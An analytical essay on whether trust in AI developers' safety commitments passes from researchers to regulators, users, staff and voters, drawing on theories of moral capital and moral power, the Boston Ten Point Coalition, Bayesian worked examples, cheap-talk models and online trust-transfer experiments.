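# Whether trust in an AI developer's safety commitments carries over from one audience to another

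## The question, the audiences and the commitments

Companies that develop advanced AI systems make public promises about safety, called safety commitments. They say how they will test a new model, guard it against theft, restrict its use, report accidents and, in some cases, stop work on it. Several groups judge these commitments: AI safety researchers, regulators and legislators, paying users, the company's own staff, and the general public.

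One such promise is a company's commitment not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has safeguards that work. Suppose AI safety researchers study the company and come to believe the promise. Does their belief give a legislator, a subscriber or a voter more reason to believe it, and do those people in fact believe it more? The answers can differ, because a legislator might have excellent reason to rely on the researchers' judgement but never hear of it, or might defer to researchers who know no more about the company than any newspaper reader does.

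### What developers have promised

The most detailed commitments are company frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Much of their content consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which a company specifies in advance a capability and the safeguards it will apply if a model reaches it. In the report's example, a model that can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons triggers tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

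*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR read. The thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" level for biological risk covers help to novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft's "High" level covers help to people with, for example, a science degree, and its "Critical" level covers help to the low-skilled. A layperson could not tell from these definitions which company is stricter, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticizes companies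 for setting their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

The White House commitments of July 2023 are broader and less exact. Seven companies signed at first and eight more in September, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores the signatories' performance. The White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. Among other things, the companies agreed to red-team their systems (attack them to find faults), protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), mark AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what each major new model can and cannot do. Items that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than anything on the market when the companies signed.

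At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework by the next summit and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed that six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework in December 2025.

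Companies made all these promises voluntarily. The White House commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, which federal regulation still does not. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from late 2026, describes an administration that favours voluntary safeguards and a Congress whose bills have yet to pass. Company frameworks have more legal backing. Since January 2026, the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York and Illinois have comparable statutes that take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act also increasingly calls for such frameworks.

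California's SB 53 gives safety commitments limited legal force because each company still writes its own framework, and may weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The strictest Seoul commitment, to hold a model back altogether, is binding under SB 53 only if the company includes it in its framework.

### Who judges the promises, and what they can see

An audience here is a group that judges the developer by the group's own concerns and can help or hurt it. Audiences are roles more than separate populations. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, sorts the people who express trust or distrust into ten kinds plus "other", and a programmer who pays for ChatGPT fits at least three of them. People also move between audiences. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement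 SB 53, lists two co-authors and an adviser who have since joined, respectively, Anthropic, the California office that receives developers' safety filings, and OpenAI.

**Researchers** want a promise precise enough that they could tell if the company broke it. They can read the frameworks and the test results that companies publish with each model, and they can run their own experiments on released models. Unless the company lets them in, they cannot examine unreleased models or observe the meetings where executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Some of that may change. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The wording of published commitments is often an obstacle too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed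 twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to tell whether the company had kept them. Researchers who lose trust can criticise the company, withhold their endorsement or decline to work with it, but they cannot fine it.

**Regulators and legislators** want a promise they can enforce and early warning when something goes wrong. They also receive information that other outsiders do not. The Seoul commitments provide for companies to share details too sensitive to publish with their home governments. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, and to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Voters and journalists cannot obtain these filings under the state's public records law, but the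 state may pass incident reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. An official who comes to trust a company because of such a report can therefore share the reasons more easily with other officials than with the public. An official who loses trust has more options than any other audience, including replacing the company's promises with state orders. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations, which are not law, that the state set baseline standards and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

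**Users** mostly want a product that works, keeps their data private and does them no harm. Using it tells them a good deal about its quality but almost nothing about whether the company would hold back a dangerous successor. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates trust in the assistant from trust in its developer, and trust in competence from trust in motives. Someone can rely on a chatbot's code and have no opinion on how well the company guards its model weights. Users who lose trust can cancel. Business customers can also write safety and reporting duties into their contracts, and Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with such duties in mind.

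A developer's **own staff** see the most, including failed tests, deadlines and arguments over whether a threshold has been crossed. They presumably want the commitment to hold even when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. They can object, resign or report a problem. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the statute to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Resignation is a weaker check than it looks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites the 2024 departures from OpenAI and argues that nothing outside a company takes over when its internal safety governance fails or its key people leave.

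The last audience is the **general public**, which wants to avoid a catastrophe it never agreed to risk. It can check very little. A citizen can read a published framework, with the company's redactions, and from 2027 an annual state summary of incidents that omits the names. The public exerts influence mainly by voting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month's midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The poll measures how much voters care about AI but gives little evidence of whom they believe, because people object to data centers for reasons unrelated to safety promises.

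The audiences least able to check a developer's safety commitments benefit most from relying on someone else's judgement. A voter, for example, would gain most from relying on the company's staff or the officials who read its confidential filings, but those people are the least free to explain their reasons in public.

### What trust is and what it rests on

The standard definition of trust, from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. By this definition, an audience trusts an AI developer when it is willing to rely on the developer in a matter where the developer's failure could harm the audience.

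This excludes cooperation and predictability, which can look like trust from outside. Mayer and colleagues separate trust from cooperation because people cooperate with parties they distrust when they have no alternative, or when a third party will punish cheating. A subscriber may stay only because they know of no better product, and a regulator may leave a company alone because it expects the penalty to deter cheating. An audience may also be able to predict exactly how a company will behave when safety and profit conflict, and distrust it for that reason.

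People differ in how readily they trust anyone. The model also includes three grounds on which one party finds another trustworthy, and each can vary independently.

- *Ability* is competence in a particular domain. Can the company tell whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen, and can it keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights? A company that builds the best programming assistant on the market has shown ability at something else.
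- *Benevolence* is the belief that the company wants to do good to this audience in particular, apart from any profit in it. A company might care a great deal about its paying customers and not much about people who live near a data center.
- *Integrity* is the belief that the company keeps to principles that the audience finds acceptable. Evidence for it includes consistent past conduct, a match between words and actions, and credible reports from other parties. The condition that the principles be acceptable matters here. A company may hold sincerely that careful developers should build dangerous technology before careless ones do. A researcher who shares that view sees a company true to its principles; a legislator who rejects it sees a company that is consistent and still not to be trusted.

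Some grounds for trust carry over from one audience to another more easily than others. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people can learn about a party's integrity from third parties before dealing with it, but learn about its benevolence towards them mostly through dealing with it. In the case of the biological-weapons promise, researchers could plausibly persuade a voter that the company knows how to run the tests and has kept its word before, but would find it harder to persuade her that the company cares what happens to her. This extends a model that Mayer and colleagues built for one individual's trust in another at work, and whose claims they offered as propositions for others to test. A company's leaders, owners and policies can all change, so beliefs about its "character" are less secure than beliefs about a colleague's.

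### Transfer and what resembles it

Transfer between audiences occurs when one audience's trust causes another's to rise or fall. For example, transfer is negative if researchers endorse a company and voters who dislike researchers trust it less as a result.

Two audiences can both come to trust a company without trust transferring from one to the other. Suppose the company delays a profitable model because a biological test went badly. Researchers read the announcement and think better of the company. Legislators read the same announcement and also think better of it, without paying any attention to the researchers. Trust rises in both groups because both judged the same conduct. Trust transferred if the legislators would have trusted the company less had it done exactly the same thing but left the researchers unimpressed. Otherwise, the conduct was a common cause. A survey that finds the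 company popular with both groups can't distinguish these cases, however large the sample.

One audience may also learn about the company through another without adopting that audience's trust. For example, a researcher posts a link to the company's test results, and a business customer reads them, finds them convincing and signs a contract. The customer judged the results for itself and would have reached the same view if a journalist with no opinion of the company had posted the link. Trust transfers when the customer can't follow the results and signs because the researcher seemed satisfied. Real cases will often be a mixture, since a researcher who admires a company may also choose to pass on its better results.

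Trust is a state of the audience, so its transfer to a new audience does not show that the developer is trustworthy, meaning that it would keep its promise. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, repeats a call from Benk and colleagues to distinguish promoting trust from justifying it, and transfer can easily promote trust without justifying it. The researchers' verdict gives the legislator a reason to believe the promise to the extent that the researchers saw something the legislator could not see, or understood it better, and would have said so if it had been bad. If they only read the company's website, or need the company's goodwill for access to its models, their verdict is much weaker evidence, though the legislator may be just as impressed by it.

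Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose researchers misjudge a company, legislators defer to the researchers, and newspapers report that both are satisfied. A voter then seems to have two independent opinions in the company's favour, but only the researchers examined the company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that companies revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, so a legislator may also be relying on the researchers' opinion of a version that the company has since withdrawn.

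## Theories of how trust passes between audiences and how self-interest stops it

A legislator who relies on researchers' opinion of an AI company relies on their reputation as well as their findings. Political theorists and sociologists have asked how a reputation persuades people, which people it persuades, and how someone loses it. Their cases come from politics, policing and schools, so applying their conclusions to an AI developer requires a further inference.

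### Moral capital

Kane (2001), in *The Politics of Moral Capital*, distinguishes wealth from capital. Hoarded money is wealth, and it becomes capital only when its owner invests it. The moral respect an organisation enjoys likewise becomes moral capital only when the organisation uses it to win support, legitimacy or mere forbearance for something that would otherwise be difficult. People grant this respect to those they judge to serve shared values faithfully and effectively. If that judgement turns negative, Kane argues, a leader's legitimacy and political survival are in danger.

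Popularity is different from moral capital, and a politician can have either without the other. People like politicians for many reasons that have nothing to do with morals, and the usual assumption is that money can buy popularity but not moral capital. Similarly, a chatbot that people enjoy can make its developer popular without earning the developer any moral capital.

Kane opens with the example of George Washington. At the end of the War of Independence, Washington commanded the only cohesive power in the country, and some people urged him to make himself king. He disbanded the army, retired and vowed never to return to public life. In 1787 delegates to the constitutional convention begged him to lend it his moral authority. He hesitated because he feared that breaking his vow would ruin the reputation they wanted to borrow. A confidant helped him decide by warning that it would be worse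 if people thought him too concerned with his reputation. Washington presided over the convention and became the first president. His fears proved mistaken because the public could see that he had broken the vow for honourable purposes, although the partisan fighting of his presidency left him deeply disheartened by the end of his second term.

Washington could have protected his reputation by staying at home, but then it would not have helped the new constitution. Kane argues more generally that using moral capital always puts it at risk, and that keeping it takes skill and luck. Researchers who endorse a company's safety plan take a similar risk. Their approval is valuable to the company partly because they have a reputation to lose if the plan turns out to be a sham.

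Visible efforts to gain moral capital tend to backfire. Kane begins his chapter on leadership with the Roman historian Sallust's remark that the less Cato courted fame, the more it followed him. Politicians know moral capital is valuable, so they hire advisers to build up their own and damage their opponents'. Kane argues that in the long run this makes politicians in general less credible and the public cynical about politics. If AI developers resemble politicians in this respect, a company that campaigns to be known as the responsible one may fail to convince people and also make them more suspicious of its competitors.

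Kane also gives an example of borrowed standing. When President Bill Clinton visited Nelson Mandela in March 1998, journalists who had spent two months pursuing Clinton over sexual scandals declined to raise the subject, even after he made a remark plainly alluding to it. A *Washington Post* correspondent thought Mandela's presence had briefly suppressed the usual appetite for controversy. That is one reporter's impression, but it illustrates how a person can benefit from someone else's good name without giving anyone new evidence about his own conduct.

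### Moral power and its three conditions

In *Moral Power*, Mehta and Winship build their theory around the fact that a reputation may impress one group but not another. They define moral power as the degree to which an actor's perceived moral stature enables it to persuade others to adopt a belief or take a course of action. It matters most when the right answer is morally ambiguous and many people have not yet taken a side.

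An actor has moral power over an audience only if the audience believes three things about it. The first is that the actor is well-intentioned, which usually means that it puts what is right or the common good ahead of its own interest. The second is that the actor is capable, both generally wise in moral matters and well informed about the issue. The third is that the actor has moral standing, as a member of the community that the question concerns. Mehta and Winship give the example of moral philosophers, who are well-intentioned and capable but have little standing on many social and political questions.

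Good intentions and capability roughly match the benevolence, integrity and ability in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust. Standing is an addition to that model, and it explains much of why moral power doesn't extend beyond a group. An evangelical minister who preaches against gay marriage may persuade other evangelicals, while atheists find his views irrelevant. Martin Luther King's reach was unusually wide because he belonged to the black, Christian and American communities and had standing in all of them. An AI researcher who endorses a company's safety tests has standing among other researchers but may have none in a town deciding whether to accept a data center.

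Mehta and Winship's more ambitious example compares speeches by two American presidents, George W. Bush at the United Nations in 2006 and Barack Obama in Cairo in 2009. The two men made very similar points about democracy, human rights and respect for Islam, yet Muslim audiences reacted to Bush with hatred and to Obama, at the time, with healthy respect. Mehta and Winship attribute the difference to the presidents' past actions, biographies and personal narratives. But their past actions on the Iraq war were very different, so the audiences may have been judging policy as much as moral stature.

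An actor needs all three conditions, so losing any one destroys its moral power. Mehta and Winship say that once people discover that an actor's position is based on self-interest, its arguments no longer persuade them. Presumably the audience had accepted the argument partly because it trusted the actor to want what was right, and now has to judge the argument without that trust. Personal attacks can therefore be very effective even when they don't address the argument itself.

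Audiences differ in what they hold against someone. John Edwards ran for president as an advocate for the poor, but he could no longer make moral claims after it came out that he had had an affair, fathered a child by it and covered it up. François Mitterrand had many affairs and remained a successful French politician, and one mistress attended his funeral with their daughter. By the same logic, if an AI company were found to profit from a safety policy, it could lose its credibility with researchers who had thought it disinterested, while investors might not be troubled because they had expected a profit motive all along.

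### The ministers who vouched for the Boston police

Boston had 152 homicides in 1990, and its police were on terrible terms with black residents. *End of a Miracle?* (Winship, 2002) describes how officers investigating the 1989 murder of a pregnant white woman constantly stopped young black men for questioning. They were relying on the word of her husband, who turned out to be the killer. The Reverend Eugene Rivers criticised the police so harshly that he became known as a "cop basher". In 1992, after gang members attacked a rival at a church funeral, Rivers and other black clergy formed the Ten Point Coalition, and within a few years they were the police's partners. Ministers and officers met gang members together, offered them help with school, jobs and family if they stopped the violence, and warned them they would go to prison if they did not.

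In this partnership, the ministers vouched for the police. Harvard Magazine's *Parish+Precinct=Peaceful Streets* (2000) reported that Winship and his student Jenny Berrien called this an "umbrella of legitimacy". Residents believed that the ministers knew everything the police were doing about youth violence and would protest loudly if any of it was illegitimate, so they took the ministers' silence as a sign that the police were behaving acceptably. According to a senior officer whom Mehta and Winship cite, this allowed the police to intervene more aggressively than they might have otherwise. It also gave the police a reason to consult the ministers before acting.

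Being clergy was not enough to make the ministers credible. Black politicians and other clergy questioned the partnership, and Boston's black newspaper scrutinised the ministers constantly. The ministers could offer evidence on all three conditions. As evidence of good intentions, they had chosen to live and work in some of the city's most dangerous neighbourhoods, and one had given up a career as a doctor. They had shown capability by defusing gang conflicts and negotiating favourable outcomes for young people facing charges. Living in the neighbourhood gave them standing, as did one minister's past membership of a gang. They had also taken part in a study of racial profiling that was highly critical of the police, so residents could see that the ministers were still willing to criticise their partner.

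Relations did improve. Braga, Hureau and Winship (2008) report in *Losing Faith?* that complaints against officers fell from 629 in 1993 to 304 in 1997. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from transferred trust. Winship told Harvard Magazine that the ministers were critical in pushing the police towards policies the community would support, so residents may simply have noticed that the police behaved better. A comparison with New York cannot separate the effect of vouching from the effect of police conduct. New York's homicides fell nearly as much without a partnership of this kind, and police shootings there set off enormous protests, but its police also used harsher tactics.

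The case is also a weak test of the theory because Winship co-wrote both the theory and much of the research on Boston. According to Brunson (2015), the earlier literature on partnerships between police and clergy contains some promising case studies but too little information to understand them in depth. The research on Boston shows in detail how vouching could work, but it does not measure how much trust the ministers transferred.

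### The teachers' unions and the Education Trust

Mehta and Winship's second case is the No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002. It required annual reading and mathematics tests in grades 3 to 8 and imposed escalating consequences on schools that failed to improve. The teachers' unions, which were among the strongest interest groups in American education, opposed this kind of accountability but lost.

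Legislators, including Democrats, told Mehta in interviews that they saw the unions as morally compromised. The unions had opposed letting districts fire teachers they considered incompetent, and legislators took this as proof that the unions put their members ahead of poor students. When the unions then argued against the new law, legislators discounted the argument because of who was making it. Mehta and Winship deliberately leave open whether the law was a good idea. An audience that stops listening to a self-interested party will sometimes miss good arguments.

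The Education Trust was a liberal think tank with fewer than 50 employees, little money and no national base of support. It argued that urban schools had failed their students and should be held accountable until they improved. Some of its staff had worked in the civil rights movement, and it published reports documenting the school system's failings. Legislators saw it as largely impartial. According to Mehta and Winship, it became integral to developing the law.

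The Education Trust's standing then helped other people. When critics accused centrists and Democrats of joining a right-wing scheme to privatise schools, the accused pointed to the support of the Education Trust and the Citizens Commission on Civil Rights. Mehta and Winship call this kind of vouching moral surrogacy. It worked because the accusation was about motives, which a civil rights group could credibly vouch for. By this reasoning, an AI company accused of promoting safety rules for its own benefit would gain more from the support of a group with no stake in the industry than from better arguments of its own.

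Moral power only partly explains what happened in Washington. In other work, Mehta says the key reason for the law was a new belief that the nation's economic future depended on its schools. That belief won support from business and both parties. The Education Trust was arguing for something many legislators already wanted.

### Whether vouching uses up a good name

Kane thinks that people put their moral capital at risk by using it. Mehta and Winship say that moral power, unlike financial or political capital, does not shrink with use, and that effective moral leadership increases it. These claims seem to conflict, and the difference matters to anyone an AI company asks for an endorsement. Researchers should endorse sparingly if each endorsement slightly reduces their credibility. If they lose credibility only when the company misbehaves, they should choose carefully but can endorse as often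 as they like.

Boston offers a rough test of whether vouching for the police used up the ministers' credibility. Over about eighteen months in 1994 and 1995, the ministers helped the police through three incidents that could have caused serious unrest. A retired black minister died when a police team raided the wrong apartment, officers beat a black undercover colleague whom they had mistaken for a suspect, and someone murdered a white prosecutor, with a description of the killer that fitted many young black men. Winship reports that the two groups worked together to see each case properly investigated. If vouching had used up the ministers' credibility, the third intervention should have gone worse than the first. Instead the partnership grew closer, and towards the end of 1996 the ministers began regularly taking part in the meetings with gang members.

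The partnership broke down after 2000, but for other reasons. Braga and colleagues describe rivalry among the leading ministers, who split the coalition into three organisations. Ten Point and an allied community centre had received an estimated $10 million in grants over some thirteen years, and the Boston coalition came to focus on seeking more. Many ministers withdrew from street work, which had been the main evidence of their good intentions. The police dropped the programme they had run with the ministers and went back to sweeps that residents resented. Between 1997 and 2006, the share of residents with little or no faith in the police to prevent crime rose from 16 percent to nearly 25 percent. That survey covers the whole city and asks about the police, so it does not measure how the ministers' own standing changed.

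The ministers' vouching had also failed with Boston's Cape Verdeans. The police asked the ministers to help them reach this community, which was suffering from gang violence. In May 2003 Rivers went on local television and blamed the violence on Cape Verdean men, who he said were drinking in bars instead of raising their sons. He at first refused to apologise. Most Cape Verdeans were Roman Catholic, and many thought an effort by mostly Protestant ministers was culturally inappropriate anyway. The ministers' standing with black Protestants in Dorchester and Roxbury did not extend to Cape Verdeans, even those who lived in the same neighbourhoods.

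On this evidence, Kane is right and so are Mehta and Winship, because a reputation can be put at risk without being used up. Washington and the ministers each risked their reputations and got them back. The ministers ran into trouble when they stopped doing the things that had earned their reputation. But their successful use of moral power also attracted grants, which gave people grounds to suspect self-interest, and the *Boston Globe* was soon describing the partnership as a cottage industry that brought in millions.

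### A worked example with probabilities

Neither theory says how much an audience's trust should change. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work it out. Suppose an audience thinks there is a probability *p* that a firm is sincere about safety, and then sees the firm do something. Let *s* be the probability that a sincere firm would do it and *i* the probability that an insincere firm would. The audience's trust after the act should be

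*p × s* / (*p × s* + (1 − *p*) × *i*).

Suppose two audiences initially see a 0.5 probability that a firm is sincere. The firm asks the government to regulate it, and both audiences agree that a sincere firm would do this with probability 0.8. These numbers are illustrative.

One audience thinks regulation would be a burden that an insincere firm would mostly avoid, and puts the chance that such a firm would ask for it at 0.4. This audience's trust rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 0.67. The other audience thinks regulation would keep out smaller competitors, so it puts the chance that an insincere firm would ask for it at 0.9. Its trust falls to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.45), or 0.47. Both audiences saw the same act and had the same prior opinion of the firm, so their trust differs only because they disagree about what an insincere firm would do.

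This defines perceived self-interest exactly, as the belief that an insincere firm would have done the same thing. That belief damages trust, and a firm can gain from an act without creating it. The definition also separates acts that fail to raise trust from acts that lower it. If the audience decides that an insincere firm would ask for regulation with probability 0.8, as often as a sincere one, it learns nothing from the request and trust stays at 0.5. Trust falls below its starting point only if the audience thinks that insincere firms are *more* likely to ask. Oddly, silence should reassure such an audience. If the firm with the 0.9 audience says nothing about regulation, trust rises to 0.67, because an insincere firm would probably have spoken up.

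The formula can also produce the sudden collapse that Mehta and Winship describe. Suppose a firm has taken three separate steps on safety, and an audience judged each one twice as likely to come from a sincere firm as from an insincere one. If the audience's trust started at 0.5, it rises to 0.89. The audience then learns of a commercial motive that would have led an insincere firm to take all three steps anyway. The steps no longer count as evidence of sincerity, so trust falls back to 0.5 even though the firm has done nothing new. If the motive makes each step slightly more likely from an insincere firm than from a sincere one (0.9 against 0.8), trust falls to 0.41.

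### When one audience's approval moves another

The same rule applies to endorsements, which are also evidence. Suppose a voter thinks that a group of researchers would endorse a good firm with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Their endorsement should raise her trust in the firm from 0.5 to 0.78. If she thinks the researchers depend on the firm for money or access, she might raise her estimate of the probability that they would endorse a bad firm to 0.6. The same endorsement then raises her trust only to 0.54.

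A dependent endorser also does less damage to trust when it declines to endorse. The voter's trust in the firm falls from 0.5 to 0.27 if the independent researchers decline, but only to 0.43 if the dependent ones do. The Boston ministers' silence reassured people because residents expected them to protest. In February 2002, after the sixth police killing of a civilian in fifteen months, the police commissioner met with about thirty-five black clergy to explain what he knew. Winship reports that the clergy had no questions. They may have trusted the commissioner, who had conceded that there might be problems with the shooting. A resident who suspected that the clergy had become too close to the police could have taken their lack of questions as evidence of that instead.

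The same arithmetic helps answer whether vouching for a firm uses up the endorser's credibility. Suppose the voter is unsure whether the researchers are independent or dependent, and assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. If they endorse a firm that turns out to be bad, her belief that they are independent falls to 0.25, because independent researchers endorse bad firms with probability 0.2 and dependent ones with probability 0.6. If the firm turns out to be good, her belief does not change, since both kinds of researcher endorse good firms equally often. Her belief rises, to 0.67, only if they refuse to endorse a firm that later proves bad. With these numbers, Mehta and Winship's claim that successful use adds to moral power is too hopeful, because endorsing a good firm adds no credibility.

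Trust should pass from one audience to another when the second audience hears of the first one's approval and thinks a good firm is more likely to receive it than a bad one. The effect is largest when the second audience is undecided. An endorsement that raises an undecided voter's trust in the firm from 0.5 to 0.78 would raise a convinced sceptic's only from 0.02 to 0.07, and a strong supporter's only from 0.95 to 0.99. This agrees with Mehta and Winship's view that moral power works on people who are uncommitted.

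Trust should not transfer if the approval never reaches the second audience, if good and bad firms are equally likely to get it, or if the endorsers know nothing that the audience does not already know. Two endorsements that rest on the same company report count as one, and a voter who treats them as independent will raise her probability that the firm is good from 0.5 to 0.92 when she should have stopped at 0.78.

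Approval can also count against a firm. Suppose the voter wants to know whether the firm will protect people like her, and she believes that the researchers have different interests from hers. She thinks there is a 0.3 probability that they would endorse a firm that would protect her, and a 0.6 probability that they would endorse one that would not. Their endorsement lowers her trust from 0.5 to 0.33, and their criticism would raise it to 0.64. She may think the researchers are honest and fully expect the firm to keep its promises to them, but object to those promises. Similar reasoning lay behind the charge, which Winship mentions, that the Ten Point ministers had sold out. People who thought the ministers should be fighting City Hall saw their good relations with it as a bad sign.

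A firm need not avoid all praise from unfriendly quarters. Praise from someone at odds with the audience lowers the audience's trust in the firm, but a critic of the firm can raise that trust more than any friend could. If a harsh critic of AI companies would endorse a good firm with probability 0.2 and a bad one with probability 0.02, the critic's endorsement raises trust from 0.5 to 0.91. Rivers was a valuable ally to the Boston police partly because he had spent years attacking them.

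### Costly commitments and cheap talk

A firm without an endorser can try to show its sincerity through a costly commitment, an action that an insincere firm would be unlikely to imitate. Suppose that convincing the public of its sincerity is worth 10 units to any firm, and that the firm is considering a binding promise to hold back dangerous models. A sincere firm would lose only 4 units, in flexibility, because it meant to hold them back anyway, while an insincere firm that meant to release them would lose 15. Only the sincere firm would gain more than it loses, so only it makes the promise, and anyone who understands these losses can tell the two firms apart.

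A promise shows that a firm is sincere only if it costs a sincere firm less than the firm gains from being believed, and costs an insincere firm more. A high cost isn't enough if it is the same for both. If being believed is worth between 8 and 12 to each firm, both would make a promise that cost 8, and neither would make one that cost 12. Heavy spending on safety conferences shows that a company has money but doesn't by itself show that it is sincere.

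The company also has to give up something real. A company that can withdraw a promise when it becomes inconvenient has given up very little, and an insincere company could easily make the same promise. California's SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, but the penalties are small compared with what a major release might earn, and the company can still weaken the framework. The audience also has to know what the company is giving up. Researchers may understand how much revenue a company loses by delaying a model for three months and find the commitment persuasive, while a voter who doesn't may take the delay for a publicity stunt.

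Claims that are free to make, unverifiable and not binding can sometimes be credible too, depending on who is listening. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) study a speaker who can make such claims to two listeners about something they don't know. Each listener acts on what she believes, and the speaker cares what both of them do. Farrell and Gibbons work out when the speaker has no reason to lie, whether speaking privately to either listener or publicly to both.

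Farrell and Gibbons's model applies to an AI developer that tells investors and regulators how powerful its new system is. The developer wants investors to think the system is strong and regulators to think it is weak. Suppose impressing investors is worth 5 to a developer with a strong system, which can put their money to use, and 2 to one with a weak system, which will soon disappoint them. Strict regulation lowers the first developer's payoff by 3 and the second's by 4. In private, neither audience can believe what it hears, because the developer with the weak system would exaggerate to investors and the one with the strong system would play it down to regulators. In public, both developers tell the truth, because the one with the strong system gains 2 on balance by admitting its strength and the one with the weak system would lose 2 by boasting. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.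 Their own examples include a firm that wants a high rating from bond-rating agencies and low wage demands from its union.

A second listener can also make a speaker dishonest when it would have told the first listener the truth in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They mention that people may write less honest letters of recommendation if the candidate will read them. If strict regulation costs a developer enough, it will understate its model's abilities in public even though it would have told a trusted research partner the truth. But Farrell and Gibbons prove that a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest with both in public.

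That result depends on the claims being impossible to check. *Lobbying with two audiences* studies a similar case where the speaker can certify what it says, and finds the reverse pattern. Mutual discipline disappears, and the speaker may be able to reveal everything to each listener in private but not to both in public. Developers are somewhere between the two models. Most of what they say about unreleased systems is hard to check, but Amodei and Altman have pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access, which would let the evaluators certify more of it. Confidential reports to a government might then contain information that no public statement would.

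In these models, one audience affects what another can believe just by listening, without vouching for the speaker or even trusting it. Having investors listen can therefore make a company's claims more credible to regulators, even if no investor has endorsed them. Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, which can keep a speaker honest when a lie would benefit it in the short run. Reputation may matter for AI developers because they deal with the same regulators and researchers year after year.

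### Do audiences reason like this?

Hardly anyone estimates the probability that an insincere firm would ask for regulation. Kane doubts that anyone can assess another person without irrational bias, and thinks that people want to find their leaders good and are easily fooled by an attractive face or by promises. Stewart's account of trust transfer doesn't require calculation either, since people extend trust to a stranger they associate with someone they already trust. If trust transfers this way, an endorser's dependence on the firm may weaken the endorsement less than the formula implies, because the audience doesn't consider what the endorser would have said about a bad firm.

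One reply is that people can behave roughly as the formula predicts without doing any sums. A resident who thinks "the ministers would have said something" has reasoned about what the ministers would do if the police misbehaved, which is most of what the formula requires. Studies of stakeholders also find that audiences weigh different qualities in an organisation, and the formula can account for this by changing what counts as a good firm.

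A worse problem is that the formula can be made to fit any result after the fact. If trust rises when a firm asks for regulation, one can say the audience put the probability of an insincere firm asking at 0.4, and if trust falls, one can say they put it at 0.9. People who already dislike a firm may also choose the higher number for that reason, in which case their judgement of its motives results from their distrust and cannot be its cause. Testing the account requires asking people beforehand how likely a self-serving firm would be to act this way, or telling only some of them about the firm's motive, and then comparing how much their trust changes.

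## Experiments on trust by association and on speakers with something to gain

An experimenter can decide who hears about an endorsement or a motive, which nobody could do in Boston or Washington. If two groups differ only in what they heard, that explains any reliable difference in their trust. Much of the experimental work on trust by association comes from the early years of online shopping, when customers had to decide whether to send money to companies they knew nothing about.

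### Shoppers and hyperlinks

Katherine Stewart's *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (2003) tested whether people who trust one website will trust an unknown company that it links to. *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites* (Stewart, 1999) had described a plan for such an experiment. Participants would shop for a laptop. They would first read a copy of a trusted site, such as a computing magazine's, with no link, one link or several links to sellers that Stewart had made up. They would then look at a seller's own site, which for some of them included a picture of a building to suggest that the company also had a physical shop. The three versions of the first site and two of the second made six groups, and Stewart aimed for at least 180 people.

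Her reasoning came from Heider's balance theory, which holds that people are uneasy when their feelings about connected things conflict. A shopper who trusts the magazine and thinks it is connected to the seller can avoid this unease by trusting the seller too. Stewart notes that the shopper can also think less of the magazine, or decide that the two companies have little to do with each other.

In the 2003 results, a link increased perceived interaction, meaning that the companies seemed to do business together, and perceived similarity. People who perceived more interaction and similarity trusted the seller more, and those who trusted the seller more were more willing to buy. The picture of the building also increased willingness to buy. The evidence that a link increased these perceptions is stronger than the evidence that the perceptions increased trust, because Stewart could decide who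 saw a link but not who perceived a relationship. Someone who liked the seller's site may have been readier both to trust the seller and to believe that a respected magazine would deal with it.

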